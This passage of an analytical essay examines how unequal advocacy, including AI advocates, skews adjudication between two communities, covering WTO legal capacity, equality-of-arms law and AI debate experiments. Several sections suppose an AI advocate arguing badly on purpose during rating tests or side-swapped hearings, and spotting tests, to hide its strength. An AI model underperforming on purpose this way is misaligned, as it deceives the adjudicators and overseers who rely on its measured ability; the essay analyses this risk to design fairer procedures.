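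Selection can also hide a real advantage. Suppose now that A's advocates triple its odds in every dispute, and that B brings only the complaints it has at least an even chance of winning. B has 100 complaints against A. With equal advocates, it would have a 75% chance of winning in 50 of them and a 50% chance in the other 50, so it would bring all 100 and win about 62. Against A's advocates, those chances fall to 50% and 25%, so B brings only the first 50 and wins about 25. B has lost more than half of its victories, but its win rate has fallen only from about 62% to 50%, which looks fair.

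The federal government's record shows signs of selection. The government chooses which of its defeats to appeal, but not which of its victories the other side appeals. In the analysis by Szmer and colleagues that accounted for legal teams, an appellant's chance of winning a judge's vote was 36 points higher when the government was the appellant and only 7 points lower when the government was the opponent. One judge told them that his colleagues all know the government won't bring a case without a strong argument. Selection would explain most of the difference between these effects, but it doesn't easily explain the 7-point reduction.

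Wheeler and his co-authors had noticed a similar pattern in state courts. Large governments were the appellants in only 29% of their cases, which suggests that they were selective about which cases to appeal. But they also defeated their opponents' appeals more often than any other kind of party, which might mean that their advocacy was better or that more of the appeals against them were hopeless.

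Settlement terms would help to separate these explanations, but court records rarely include them. The shared government of A and B could require communities to report settlement terms, so that it would at least know what kinds of disputes were settled without a ruling.

### Governments against governments

Most of these cases set an organization against a person. Disputes between governments are closer to the dispute between A and B, which are both communities. In the federal courts of appeals, the federal government had a net advantage of 16.9 points over state and local governments, about half its advantage over individuals. In the state supreme courts, cities and states were 23.2 points ahead of small towns, but Wheeler and his co-authors had only 34 such cases from a century. It seems that small towns were still at a disadvantage against states, even though they were governments with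 their own lawyers.

These governments shared a country and a constitution. Independent states are an even closer parallel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) has heard hundreds of their disputes since 1995. Its members agree to common trade rules, and a panel can rule on whether a member has broken them. The WTO has no prosecutor, so a government has to notice for itself that a foreign measure is breaking the rules, work out what this costs its exporters, and make the case. Researchers call the ability to do this legal capacity.

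Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, asked how poor countries choose which members to complain about. If these countries feared retaliation, they would avoid powerful opponents. If they were short of lawyers and officials, they would save those they had for the most valuable complaints, which tend to be against countries with large markets. They found that the pattern of complaints fitted a shortage of lawyers and officials better than a fear of retaliation.

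A poor country might therefore win every complaint it brought against a large economy and still be harmed by smaller trading partners whose violations it never had the staff to pursue. If B can afford one dispute a year, it will probably contest the education charge and put up with everything else A does.

Legal capacity may also affect how other countries behave before any dispute begins. For *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (2009), Marc Busch, Eric Reinhardt and Gregory Shaffer surveyed WTO members about their staff and expertise in trade law. They found that countries with more legal capacity were less likely to face antidumping duties (extra tariffs on imports that a government says are being sold too cheaply) and more likely to challenge them at the WTO. This suggests that a government thinking of breaking the rules prefers to target countries that won't sue.

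The survey cannot prove that capacity was the cause, because countries that trade a lot have more reason to hire trade lawyers, and countries that bring many complaints learn from the experience. But the result fits Galanter's view that much of a repeat player's advantage arises before anyone goes to court. If community A knew that community B never complained, A could charge members more for moving to B than to a community with a formidable advocate.

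Governments have tried to narrow this gap through the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, an independent organization in Geneva that opened in 2001 to advise developing countries and represent them in disputes. Richer countries pay for much of its work, and it charges its poorest clients the least. If two of its clients are on opposite sides, it can use a list of outside lawyers to find one for either client.

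In 2004 the Centre helped Bangladesh challenge Indian antidumping duties on batteries. This was the first WTO complaint by a least-developed country. India removed the duties, and the two countries settled without a ruling, so Bangladesh's success does not appear in any count of who wins before WTO panels.

One success doesn't establish how much difference the Centre makes in general. Countries decide whether to ask for its help, and presumably they ask when they think they have a case. Comparing its clients' win rates with those of other countries would therefore have the same weakness as the early studies of legal aid. The Centre also cannot help a government that has not noticed a problem, unless it looks for problems on that government's behalf.

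The two sides' advocates may be more evenly matched at the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states over borders, treaties and the use of force. Shashank Kumar and Cecily Rose (2014) studied the lawyers who appeared there between 1999 and 2012 and found that a small group of regulars did much of the arguing. Most were men from developed countries, many of them professors of international law, and they represented rich and poor states alike.

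A poor state that can pay one of these regulars gets much the same skill and experience as its opponent. In the 1980s Nicaragua hired several leading international lawyers for its case against the United States over support for armed rebels, and it won, although the United States had stopped taking part by then. But a good advocate still depends on the client for evidence. In a border dispute, that evidence may be old maps, treaties and records of who collected taxes in a village, which a state with poor archives may be unable to produce.

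## Corrections that make the advocates more equal

Nicaragua could hire advocates as good as its opponent's, but B cannot afford to match A. The government that A and B share could narrow the gap by helping B or restricting A. Similar proposals for human courts are old, and some have met fierce opposition. Gilles and Friedman's *Examining the Case for Socialized Law* recounts that when American lawyers proposed government-funded legal services in the 1930s, critics called the plan Communist.

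### Fairness and accuracy

Agmon (2020) points out in *Undercutting Justice* that people can have a valid complaint about an unfair procedure even when the result is correct. B could therefore object to facing a budget four times its own even if A would have won anyway. Frederick Wilmot-Smith bases his book *Equal Justice* (2019) on the idea that the rich have no greater claim to justice than the poor. According to a review in Middle Templar, he wants both parties to a case to have equal resources. He would cap lawyers' fees, forbid lawyers to sell their services privately and abolish private arbitration.

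The philosopher Alan Wertheimer had already argued for equality in *The Equalization of Legal Resources* (1988), mainly because he expected it to produce more correct rulings. He thought bringing poor litigants up to the level of rich ones was too demanding, so he proposed bringing the rich down in some civil cases.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *Leveling Down Legal Resources*, shows that making advocates more equal might make rulings less accurate. Suppose a judge who hears equal advocates decides 80 of 100 disputes correctly, and each side deserves to win 50. The richer side then uses its money to win 60 disputes instead of 50. If it deserved to lose all ten of those extra wins, the judge is now right in only 70 disputes. If it deserved to win all ten, the judge is right in 90. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks money prevents mistakes more often than it causes them, and asks anyone who disagrees for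 hard evidence.

The contest formula gives the opposite answer for the same 100 disputes. Suppose the better case is always better by 4 to 1, so that equal advocates produce 80 correct rulings, and A's advocates multiply its odds of winning by four. A then wins 94% of the disputes it deserves to win and 50% of those it deserves to lose, and the adjudicator is right in only 72. A was already winning most of the disputes it deserved to win, so its money changed more rulings in the others. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's extra skill also did more harm than good, which gives this result some support, although nobody was there to argue against Claude.

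But the answer changes if A usually has the better case. If A deserved to win 80 of the 100 disputes, the same advantage would raise the number of correct rulings from 80 to about 85, but B would win only half of the disputes it deserved to win, instead of four fifths. Anyone who cared only about accuracy would leave A's advantage alone, so the case for helping B would have to rest on fairness.

### What equality of arms requires

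European human rights law treats equality of arms as part of a fair trial. A well-known example is *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. McDonald's had sued two campaigners in England for libel over a leaflet. One was a part-time bar worker earning at most £65 a week, and the other was an unwaged single parent. English law provided no legal aid for libel cases. McDonald's spent an estimated £10 million or more, while the campaigners seem to have raised about £40,000, a ratio of roughly 250 to 1.

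The trial took 313 days in court and involved 130 witnesses. The campaigners proved some of the leaflet's claims but lost on others, and the English courts ordered them to pay £36,000 and £40,000. The European Court held that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair, without having to decide whether the campaigners would have won with lawyers.

The European Court of Human Rights requires that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage, but it does not require total equality. The requirements depend on the stakes, the complexity of the case and the party's ability to represent itself. In an earlier libel case, the Court had accepted the lack of legal aid because the defendant was an experienced journalist who had to prove one main allegation in a trial of about two weeks.

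A could argue that four to one is a much smaller advantage than 250 to one, and that B has a reasonable opportunity to present its case. The table shows A's chance of winning if the government reduced A's advantage. B still has the better case by 3 to 2, and r is the decisiveness of effort.

| A's effort compared with B's | A wins if r = 0.5 | A wins if r = 1 | A wins if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
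| 4 to 1 | 57% | 73% | 91% |
| 2 to 1 | 49% | 57% | 73% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Equal | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At r = 1, cutting A's advantage from 4:1 to 2:1 lowers its chance of winning from 73% to 57%, so A is still the favourite despite having the weaker case. B becomes the favourite only when A's advantage falls below 1.5:1, and at full equality A's chance is 40%. A rule against substantial disadvantage might therefore allow a gap large enough to decide the dispute.

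### Objections to restricting the stronger side

One objection is that A should be free to spend its own money on its own defence. Gilles and Friedman report Wilmot-Smith's reply that a state doesn't interfere with anyone's freedom by refusing to enforce a contract. An adjudicator could similarly limit how much it reads from A without stopping A from writing more. But A cannot take the dispute to another adjudicator, so it has more reason than most litigants to want to choose how it argues. Still, Agmon notes that even strong defenders of the market, including Nozick, do not propose selling the work of judges.

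Another objection is that taking resources from the rich does nothing for the poor. Gilles and Friedman would first try spending much more on legal aid. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, had a budget of $410 million in 2017, less than the revenue of any of the hundred largest private law firms. They also argue that poor people often face the state or have no lawyer, so restricting rich people's lawyers would not help them much. This objection matters less for B, whose opponent is the richer community.

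In a dispute, one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage, so Agmon argues that restricting the rich side helps the poor one. But he rejects Wertheimer's plan because it could leave both sides with inadequate advocates. That would be fair in the way a coin toss is fair, but the judge would be unlikely to find the right answer. Agmon would instead guarantee each side a minimum standard of advocacy that depends on the type of case, then bring the richer side down to the poorer side's level. Two rich parties could spend what they liked against each other. A would face a limit against B, but perhaps not against a community as rich as itself.

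A may also spend more because it cares more. In Katz's model, A would spend four times as much if the ruling were worth four times as much to it. Agmon replies that courts exist to provide justice, not to satisfy preferences, and that in practice most people's spending depends on what they can afford. This reply seems right for a dispute that affects only A and B, but it is less convincing if the ruling will set a precedent for all of A's charges, because a mistake would then harm more people. Limiting A could also harm other communities, which have to live with the precedent even if the limit kept out a sound argument.

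### One advocate model for every community

The government could give A and B the same AI model with the same computing budget, and accept submissions only from that model. Experimenters do much the same when they have copies of one model debate each other. Wilmot-Smith wanted to ban private practice partly because rich clients would otherwise draw the best lawyers away from everyone else. This is less of a problem with AI, because one model can represent every community at once.

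A could get around the rule by preparing its case with a stronger private model and giving the finished arguments to the shared one. Suttle and Lillis's experiment suggests this would work. When two copies of a model argued against each other, the copy that had read the arguments from the real case won up to 68% of the time. If those cases were evenly balanced, an advantage of that size would raise A's chance of winning the dispute over the charge from 40% to about 59%. The government could forbid outside help, but it may not be able to tell a memo by a private AI from one by A's own staff.

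Carro and colleagues found that models argue better for positions they already prefer, so a shared advocate may also serve some values better than others. Replacing both advocates with another model can reveal this bias, which a side swap can't. Suppose A wins 60% of a large number of trials when both sides use one model, and 45% when both use another. The case and the adjudicator are the same, so the difference must come from the models. The test would not show which model, if either, was neutral.

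Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, takes nearly the opposite approach. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has a personal AI advocate that learns their values and circumstances. He cites research in which people wanted a negotiating agent to share their ethical limits and preferred tactics. A religious community might want an advocate that can explain a sacred obligation without restating it as a loss of income. If each community trained its own advocate, however, A could pay for better training.

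Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that uses a single provider could become dependent on it and weaken competition. Letting communities pick from several approved models would reduce this risk and give them some choice of values. But the models would have to be about equally strong, and someone would have to measure that.

### Matching and handicaps

Agmon quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who thought that a fair boxing match rules out a large difference in weight, and that a fair race between boats of different sizes requires a handicap. The government could similarly let A and B use only advocates of about the same strength, or give the stronger advocate less time.

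Test debates could provide ratings for the advocates on the Elo scale, which Khan and colleagues used for AI debaters. An advocate that multiplies its side's odds by four would be rated about 240 points above its opponent. To keep A from becoming the favourite in the dispute over the charge, the government would have to keep the two advocates' ratings within about 70 points of each other.

A single rating may be too crude for this because models have different strengths, as *LegalWorld* found. Two advocates with equal ratings could be very unequal in a dispute about A's accounts. Khan and colleagues gave separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers, but this would be impossible on hard questions, where nobody knows which answers are right. A rating also depends on the judge, so it would need updating whenever the adjudicator changed.

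A would have a reason to make its advocate look weak. It could instruct the advocate to argue badly in the test debates, so that it gets a low rating, and then to argue well in the real dispute. The government could prevent this by running the tests and writing the instructions itself, but then the tests wouldn't measure A's skill at writing instructions. In the negotiations that Imas and colleagues studied, instructions explained much of the difference in results.

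### Limits on length and computing power

Limiting the length of submissions works best when the stronger side wins by writing more. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI did no better than coached human debaters once it had to write at human length and speed. This suggests a page limit could help a community that refuses to use AI.

A page limit would do less to equalize two AI advocates. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the stronger advocate had a clear advantage even though neither could write more than 300 words. The limit also leaves A free to write a hundred drafts and submit the best, a method that made a small model much more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

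A limit on computing power would restrict the extra drafts, if the government could enforce it. The government could measure the computing power A's advocate uses on government machines, but not what A uses elsewhere before the dispute begins. Sharp and colleagues add that limits on the power of agents could hold back innovation. A limit that applied only to disputes before the adjudicator would probably hold back innovation less than a general one.

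Equal limits can also hurt the weaker side. According to the British government, the two campaigners' evidence and arguments took up most of the McDonald's trial. They had to prove a long list of claims, and they made slow progress without lawyers. If the judge had given both sides the same short time, McDonald's would probably have benefited. B may likewise need more pages than A to explain why a bill can keep people from leaving.

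### A guaranteed minimum

The government could instead guarantee B an adequate advocate and let A spend what it likes. Sharp and colleagues discuss a general version of this idea, universal basic agency, in which everyone would be entitled to AI agents good enough to be useful, even if other people had better ones or more. They leave open whether a government should provide the agents itself or subsidize private ones, and how good the agents would have to be. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law already offers poor countries similar help from human lawyers.

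How well a minimum works depends on whether additional spending keeps improving a side's chances. In the earlier survey example, A's fourfold spending hardly mattered once B could afford nine surveys, so a minimum that paid for nine would remove most of A's advantage without restricting A. If the odds instead depend only on the ratio of the two budgets, a minimum that doubles B's budget lowers A's chance of winning from 73% to 57%, and A can undo this by doubling its own budget.

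The right minimum also depends on how complex the dispute is, and A can make it more complex. The McDonald's case had 28 hearings before the trial began. If B's guaranteed minimum covered two weeks of an advocate's work in a dispute over an exit charge, A could raise enough side issues to use up the two weeks. Simpler procedures would help, and the European Court of Human Rights accepts them as an alternative to legal aid. The Court also found that occasional help from volunteer lawyers was no substitute for an experienced lawyer who stayed with the case. In a complex dispute, B's guaranteed advocate would need to stay for the whole case.

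B would also have to know when to ask for help. The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's Project Deal did not seem to notice their disadvantage, so a service offered only on request might not reach many communities that need it.

Communities could also pool their resources. Krier imagines 10,000 residents near a factory whose agents form a bargaining coalition almost instantly. If B and three others of its size each objected to A's charge, together they could match A's budget and reduce A's chance of winning to 40%. But each would be tempted to let the others pay, because all four would benefit from a good precedent. A could also break up the coalition by offering one member a refund.

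Even perfectly equal advocates wouldn't make A and B equal in every negotiation. Krier distinguishes negotiations that depend on how much each side is willing to pay from those in which everyone has an equal vote. In the first kind, a rich community can still outbid a poor one.

### Subsidies and costs

A subsidy can be tied to what the other side spends. If a public fund gave B one unit for every unit A spent beyond B's own budget, B could always match A, and A's chance of winning would stay at 40% however much A spent. A would then have little reason to spend more than B's own budget, so the fund might rarely have to pay. But this works only if A reports its spending honestly, and A could hide the cost of its advocates in its schools budget, for example.

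Courts can also shift costs from one side to the other. In England the loser normally pays the winner's reasonable costs, but the European Court of Human Rights notes that losers who receive legal aid usually don't have to. Suppose A spends 4 units, B spends 1, and A wins 73% of the time. The table shows each side's average cost if the loser pays the winner's full costs.

| Who pays | A's average cost | B's average cost |
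|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | 4 | 1 |
| The loser pays for both sides | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| A pays for both if it loses, but B never pays A's costs | 4.3 | 0.7 |

Making the loser pay both sides' costs favours the better case when the advocates are equal. If each side spent 1 unit and A won 40% of the time, B would pay 0.8 on average and A would pay 1.2. But when A's advocates are much stronger, B usually loses, so on average it pays most of the cost of the advocates who defeat it. B might then never bring a complaint.

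Protecting B from having to pay A's costs solves this problem but makes weak complaints cheap to bring. Legal aid schemes usually deal with that by checking whether an applicant has a reasonable chance of winning. Someone would have to judge B's chances before B had an advocate to explain its case.

### Evidence and preparation

Most of these measures apply to what the advocates submit, but the evidence also comes from investigators, experts and records. Agmon counts experts and investigators as legal resources for this reason. Suppose A spends four times as much as B on argument and four times as much on evidence, and each advantage doubles A's odds of winning. Together they quadruple its odds and give it a 73% chance. If the government equalized only the argument, A's chance would fall to 57%.

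If A has 8 units in total and may spend only 1 on argument, it could then move the other 7 to evidence, compared with B's 1. On the same assumptions, its chance rises again to about 64%. The even split between argument and evidence is invented for the example, but A could respond in the same way whatever the split.

A good AI advocate may also be unable to reach the evidence. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how websites block AI agents or give them worse access, often secretly. American law and the sites' own terms of service largely allow this. A could publish its fee waivers on a website that people can read but B's agent cannot. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. The shared rules could include this right, but it would cover only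 information that B's members may already see, not A's internal accounts.

Rich communities could also avoid the rules by taking their disputes with each other to private arbitrators. Agmon mentions this risk to his own proposal, and Wilmot-Smith would ban private arbitration. If the shared rules give B a right to the adjudicator, no one can force it into arbitration, but it would lose the benefit of the precedents that the privately arbitrated disputes would have set.

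### Whether cheap AI narrows the gap

These corrections may be unnecessary if AI makes good advocacy cheap, but that depends on how AI helps. If it halves the cost of advocacy for both sides, A can still buy four times as much as B, and under the contest formula its chance of winning stays at 73%. If AI instead gives each side the same fixed amount of help, worth four times B's own effort, the totals are 8 for A and 5 for B, and A's chance falls to about 52%.

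The first randomized experiment on AI help with legal work found some evidence of this kind of levelling. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 60 law students four tasks, such as drafting a contract or a client memo, with or without GPT-4. The AI cut their working time by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, but changed the quality only slightly, by between −0.07 and +0.24 points on a four-point scale. On the tasks where it helped most, the weakest students improved the most, possibly in part because the strongest were already close to the top of the scale.

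Later tools helped more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 students took part. The tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of six tasks, and did especially well at drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025) quotes the finding that both tools significantly improved quality, unlike GPT-4 in earlier research. But these are average gains, so we can't tell from them whether the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones.

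In these experiments, every student who used a given tool had the same version of it, and the students still did the work themselves. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling seen in such studies will last once agents carry out whole jobs with little human input. A good tool can give a weak lawyer some of the skill that a strong lawyer already has. When agents do the work, the skill of A's lawyers matters less, but A can buy more and better agents.

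Sharp and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. Widely available agents could do work that used to require expensive experts and help small groups run campaigns and draft proposals. People can instruct agents in ordinary language, so users may need less technical skill as the technology improves. ChatGPT use has already grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries, far beyond that of earlier, more technical AI tools.

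But equal access does not guarantee equal benefits, because people differ in what they know and how well they use an agent. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend more on their agents. If B has no human lawyers and its AI provider has an outage on the day of the hearing, B may have nobody to argue its case, while A can send its own staff.

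## Corrections made by the adjudicator itself

The government can make the advocates more equal only to the extent that it can see each community's spending and choice of models. The adjudicator could instead accept that the advocates are unequal and change how it decides. It could investigate for itself, require the better-informed party to prove its claims, hear the dispute again with the advocates swapped, or give less weight to the stronger advocate's arguments.

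### Investigating and arguing both sides

Judges in much of continental Europe already lead the inquiry, an approach called inquisitorial procedure. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes how such a judge reads a file on the case before the trial, questions the witnesses first and leaves the parties only a few points to add. In adversarial procedure, the norm in England and the United States, the parties question the witnesses and the judge mostly listens. The active judges in the Massachusetts unemployment appeals, where lawyers made no clear difference, worked more like continental judges.

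An adjudicator could also combine its own inquiry with the hearing, since Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* treats the choice between them as a sliding scale. Suppose the inquiry into the education charge gives A a 40% chance, the same as A would have if the advocates were equal, and the hearing gives A 73%. If the adjudicator weighs the two equally, by multiplying their odds and taking the square root, A's chance is 57%. That removes half of A's advantage, but only if the inquiry is neutral.

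The best-known experiments on this come from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, at the University of North Carolina in the 1970s. In 1972, with Allan Lind, they gave students fifty statements about a tavern brawl, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. Some students heard one person read all fifty, while others heard a prosecutor read one half and a defence lawyer the other. The format made no significant difference among students with no prior view. But among students whom the researchers had led to expect guilt, those who heard a single presenter were more likely to convict.

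Damaska objected that the student judges were passive in both versions, so neither tested a judge who investigates, and that they received established facts instead of testimony. Nobody knew the right verdict either, so the students who resisted their bias may have been the ones who got it wrong. The result still suggests that an adjudicator that already leans one way should hear each side's case from a separate advocate, even if it has gathered all the facts itself.

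In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 law students act as lawyers in a similar case and buy facts about it, with each fact costing more than the last. Some students were partisans, paid partly for winning. Others had to help the judge reach a fair decision. The researchers controlled what share of the facts would favour each side, then compared it with the share among the facts that reached the judge.

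| Who investigated | 25% of facts found favour one side | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 25% reach the judge | 50% | 75% |
| A partisan for that side and a neutral lawyer | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two opposing partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |

The neutral lawyers reported what they found. When only one lawyer was partisan, the record shifted by 8 to 13 points. A partial reform, in which B relied on the adjudicator's inquiry while A kept its advocate, would therefore tilt the record towards A.

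Two partisans made the weaker case look better than it was, because a partisan who kept finding unfavourable facts kept buying more. These partisans bought about 26 facts on average, against 20 for a neutral lawyer. The extra facts are useful if the first ones were an unlucky sample, but misleading if they were typical. Otherwise partisans searched no harder than neutral lawyers, which counts a little against Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that a judge needs partisans to get a thorough search. But all the students faced the same prices, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one side can afford to keep searching.

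Whether the adjudicator should ask the questions may depend on what B already knows. In an experiment by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000), *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, the party who ought to lose knew a damaging fact. A referee who ran the inquiry decided more accurately than one who only listened when the other party knew nothing about the fact, but less accurately when the other party had some hint of it. So if A secretly waives its charge for friendly communities, the adjudicator should question A if B has no idea, but B should probably be allowed to do so if it has heard a rumour.

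An investigator can also settle on an answer too early. Damaska notes that a judge needs some theory of the case to ask sensible questions, and then tends to be more receptive to facts that fit it. An adjudicator that builds both sides' cases itself faces a similar danger. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that law students favoured a randomly assigned side within 40 minutes, despite reminders. Unlike a human judge, an AI adjudicator can have one copy of itself build A's case and another build B's, then give both to a fresh copy that has argued neither. But all three copies would share the same blind spots.

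Nobody seems to have tested, on contested disputes, whether an AI judge can correct the advantage by thinking of arguments the advocates missed. Some experiments don't allow it. The AI judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), for example, were told not to introduce arguments or evidence of their own. The closest evidence comes from Suttle and Lillis, who ran large commercial models at higher and lower reasoning settings. A judge that reasons for longer has more chance to think of missed points. In five of six comparisons, the higher setting lowered the stronger advocate's average win rate, but only by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A direct test would have the same judges write out the best case for each side before reading the advocates' arguments, and check whether the advocates then had less effect on the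 outcome.

The adjudicator would also have to show the parties what it had written, because A might have a good reply to an argument that B never made. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal scholar Peter Cane, who says a fair hearing includes the right to a decision based only on material that the parties could see and answer. Communities also may not want an adjudicator that does everything itself. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that people in experiments invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whatever they are used to at home.

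### Putting the burden on the party with the records

A simpler approach is for the adjudicator to leave the search to the parties and hold missing evidence against the one that should have had it. In Shin's model, this made B's lack of investigators almost harmless. Human decision makers may not reason that way, however. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when no decisive fact emerged at a hearing, people did not draw the inferences Shin had assumed. Those who only listened to the parties were more likely to divide the money equally than those who investigated for themselves. An AI adjudicator would therefore need the rule about missing evidence in its instructions.

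It would also need to know which party is better informed. Asking who keeps the relevant records is easier than measuring each side's general ability to investigate. A has the accounts and decides on waivers, so A should have to prove what schooling costs and that everyone pays the same. B should have to prove what happened to the people who have already moved there. Nobody has a record of the people who stayed in A because of the charge, so the adjudicator might have to survey them in confidence.

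This gives A a reason to keep good records, but it can also be unfair to A. A may never have studied why its members stay, and would then lose because it couldn't prove that the charge deters nobody. The burden should cover only facts that a well-run community would normally record.

A burden of proof cannot settle what a rule means. A and B could agree on every fact about the charge and still disagree about what "obstruct" means. The shared rules could include a tie-breaker, for example that doubts are resolved in favour of the freedom to leave. Courts do something similar when they read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. But this tie-breaker would favour complaints like B's in every future dispute, so the communities should choose it themselves.

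### Swapping sides and reversing the order

An adjudicator could also use a side swap to decide a dispute, ruling only if the same community won both before and after the advocates changed places. The table applies this rule to the education charge, where A would win 40% of the time with equal advocates. The calculation treats the two hearings as independent.

| A's advocate multiplies its side's odds by | A wins with its own advocate | A wins with B's advocate | Same winner both times | B's share of those rulings |
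|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal advocates) | 40% | 40% | 52% | 69% |
| 2 | 57% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| 4 | 73% | 14% | 34% | 69% |

The last column is the same in every row because the advocates' skill cancels out. B wins 69% of these rulings instead of 60% because a weaker case is less likely to win twice.

The problem is that about two thirds of the disputes in the bottom row end without a ruling. If A's charge stays in force when there is no ruling, A keeps it 77% of the time, more than the 73% it would get with no correction. If an unresolved dispute instead counts against A, A keeps the charge only 10% of the time. The rule for unresolved disputes therefore matters more than the swap.

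A better method is to combine the two hearings. Picking one at random gives A a 44% chance in the bottom row. If the adjudicator can say how strongly it leans in each hearing, multiplying A's two odds and taking the square root restores A's chance to exactly 40%. This would waste few hearings, but it relies on the adjudicator reporting its leanings accurately.

A could easily sabotage the second hearing, in which its advocate argues for B, by having that advocate argue badly on purpose. A's side would then win both times, and the result would appear not to depend on which advocate argued for which side. To prevent this, the adjudicator would have to run fresh copies of both models without telling them who had hired them. A would then have to hand over its model, and the copies would lack the instructions and private research that may have made A's advocate good.

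Exchanging the advocates also does not change each side's access to evidence. Whoever argues for B in the second hearing still has no access to the witnesses who live in A.

Reversing the order of the submissions is much easier because it needs no help from the parties. Carro and colleagues routinely showed each debate in both orders. Even the steadiest judge in Suttle and Lillis's experiment changed 11% of its verdicts after a reversal, so an adjudicator that ruled only when both orders agreed would probably leave at least one hard dispute in nine undecided. Here too, it would do better to run each order several times and combine the results. Using both orders removes an arbitrary influence on the ruling, but it doesn't reduce A's advantage in skill, since A has the better advocate in both.

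### Subtracting the skill gap

The adjudicator could measure the gap between the advocates once and allow for it afterwards, instead of rehearing every dispute. Suppose A's advocate wins 70% of a long series of side-swapped trials against B's. Its odds of winning are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because effects that multiply the odds can then be added and subtracted. A's advocate has a log-odds advantage of 0.85.

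In the real dispute, the adjudicator leans 65% towards A after hearing both sides, which is a log-odds of 0.62. Subtracting 0.85 leaves −0.23, or 44%, so the correction changes the ruling from A to B. In the contest model this correction is exact, and would bring A's 73% chance back to 40%.

Real skill is harder to discount because part of it is finding true points. A's advocate may have discovered that A cancels the charge for anyone who earns too little to pay. That is a good reason to lean towards A, but an adjudicator that discounted for skill would discount this reason along with A's polished prose.

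Suttle and Lillis's results allow a rough estimate of how much skill is of this useful kind. With DeepSeek's chat model as judge, seeing the arguments from the real case raised GPT-4o's win rate against itself to 68%, an advantage of 0.76 in log-odds. The gap between the strongest and weakest advocates before the same judge was about 2.2, so good points could account for roughly a third of it. The same calculation for the other three judges gives between 23% and 37%, though only the DeepSeek result was statistically significant by itself. The rest of the gap may also include substance, such as a clearer explanation of a difficult rule. An adjudicator that subtracted the whole gap would therefore probably discard much that it should keep.

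The gap also varies from case to case. When Qwen3-32B judged with reasoning switched on and the advocates had seen the real arguments, the stronger advocate won 80% of trials on American cases and 56% on Irish cases. With so few trials, the Irish result is consistent with chance. A discount measured on the American cases would be far too large for the Irish ones.

Even within one field of law, the discount depends on how close the test cases were. Suppose the merits favored one side by odds of 9 to 1 in every test case. An advocate would then need a log-odds advantage of about 1.9, not 0.85, to win 70% of the trials, because most results were nearly certain whoever argued. In a close dispute, the adjudicator should therefore lower its 65% leaning to 22% instead of 44%.

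Strong cases may attract strong advocates. If a community with a good case hires the best advocate 60% of the time, and one with a poor case does so 40% of the time, hiring that advocate raises the log-odds that the case is good by 0.41, nearly half of the 0.85 discount. Side-swapped trials measure skill separately from the quality of the case, but an adjudicator that discounts for skill and ignores the evidence from hiring will be too hard on good cases. The effect may be smaller with AI advocates, which can take any number of cases, but A might still save its largest computing budget for disputes it thinks it should win.

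Communities could also hide their advocates' ability from the adjudicator, as they could from a rating system. If A's advocate deliberately underperforms and wins only 55% of the trials, the discount shrinks to 0.20. The adjudicator's leaning toward A then falls only from 65% to 60%, and A wins. An honest community with an equally good advocate would lose the same dispute. Surprise tests on real past disputes would make underperforming harder to plan, but an advocate that can recognize a test can still do it.

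If the discount worked perfectly, it would remove most of the reason to hire a good advocate, and the adjudicator would then hear worse arguments from everyone. A partial discount would preserve some of that incentive. The adjudicator could also restate both sides' points in the same plain style and decide from the restatements. This would not require rating the advocates' skill, although an advocate's framing could easily survive the rewriting.

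### Would a far more capable adjudicator need advocates?

Most of these difficulties would disappear if the adjudicator could think of every argument by itself. Advocates would have nothing to add, so A's money would buy no advantage. Some evidence supports this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that an extra round of rebuttal helped a weakened judge but, in preliminary tests, gave a standard judge no advantage. Elasky and colleagues also found that critics made no significant difference to judges that were already as good as the critics at spotting wrong answers.

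Those experiments used questions with checkable answers, and the judges had all the information they needed. An adjudicator can't work out by reasoning alone whether A waived its charge for a friendly community last spring. One far more capable than today's models could demand the records, and would be better at guessing which ones to demand. But it would still depend on A to produce them, and on somebody in B to mention that a cousin had left A without paying.

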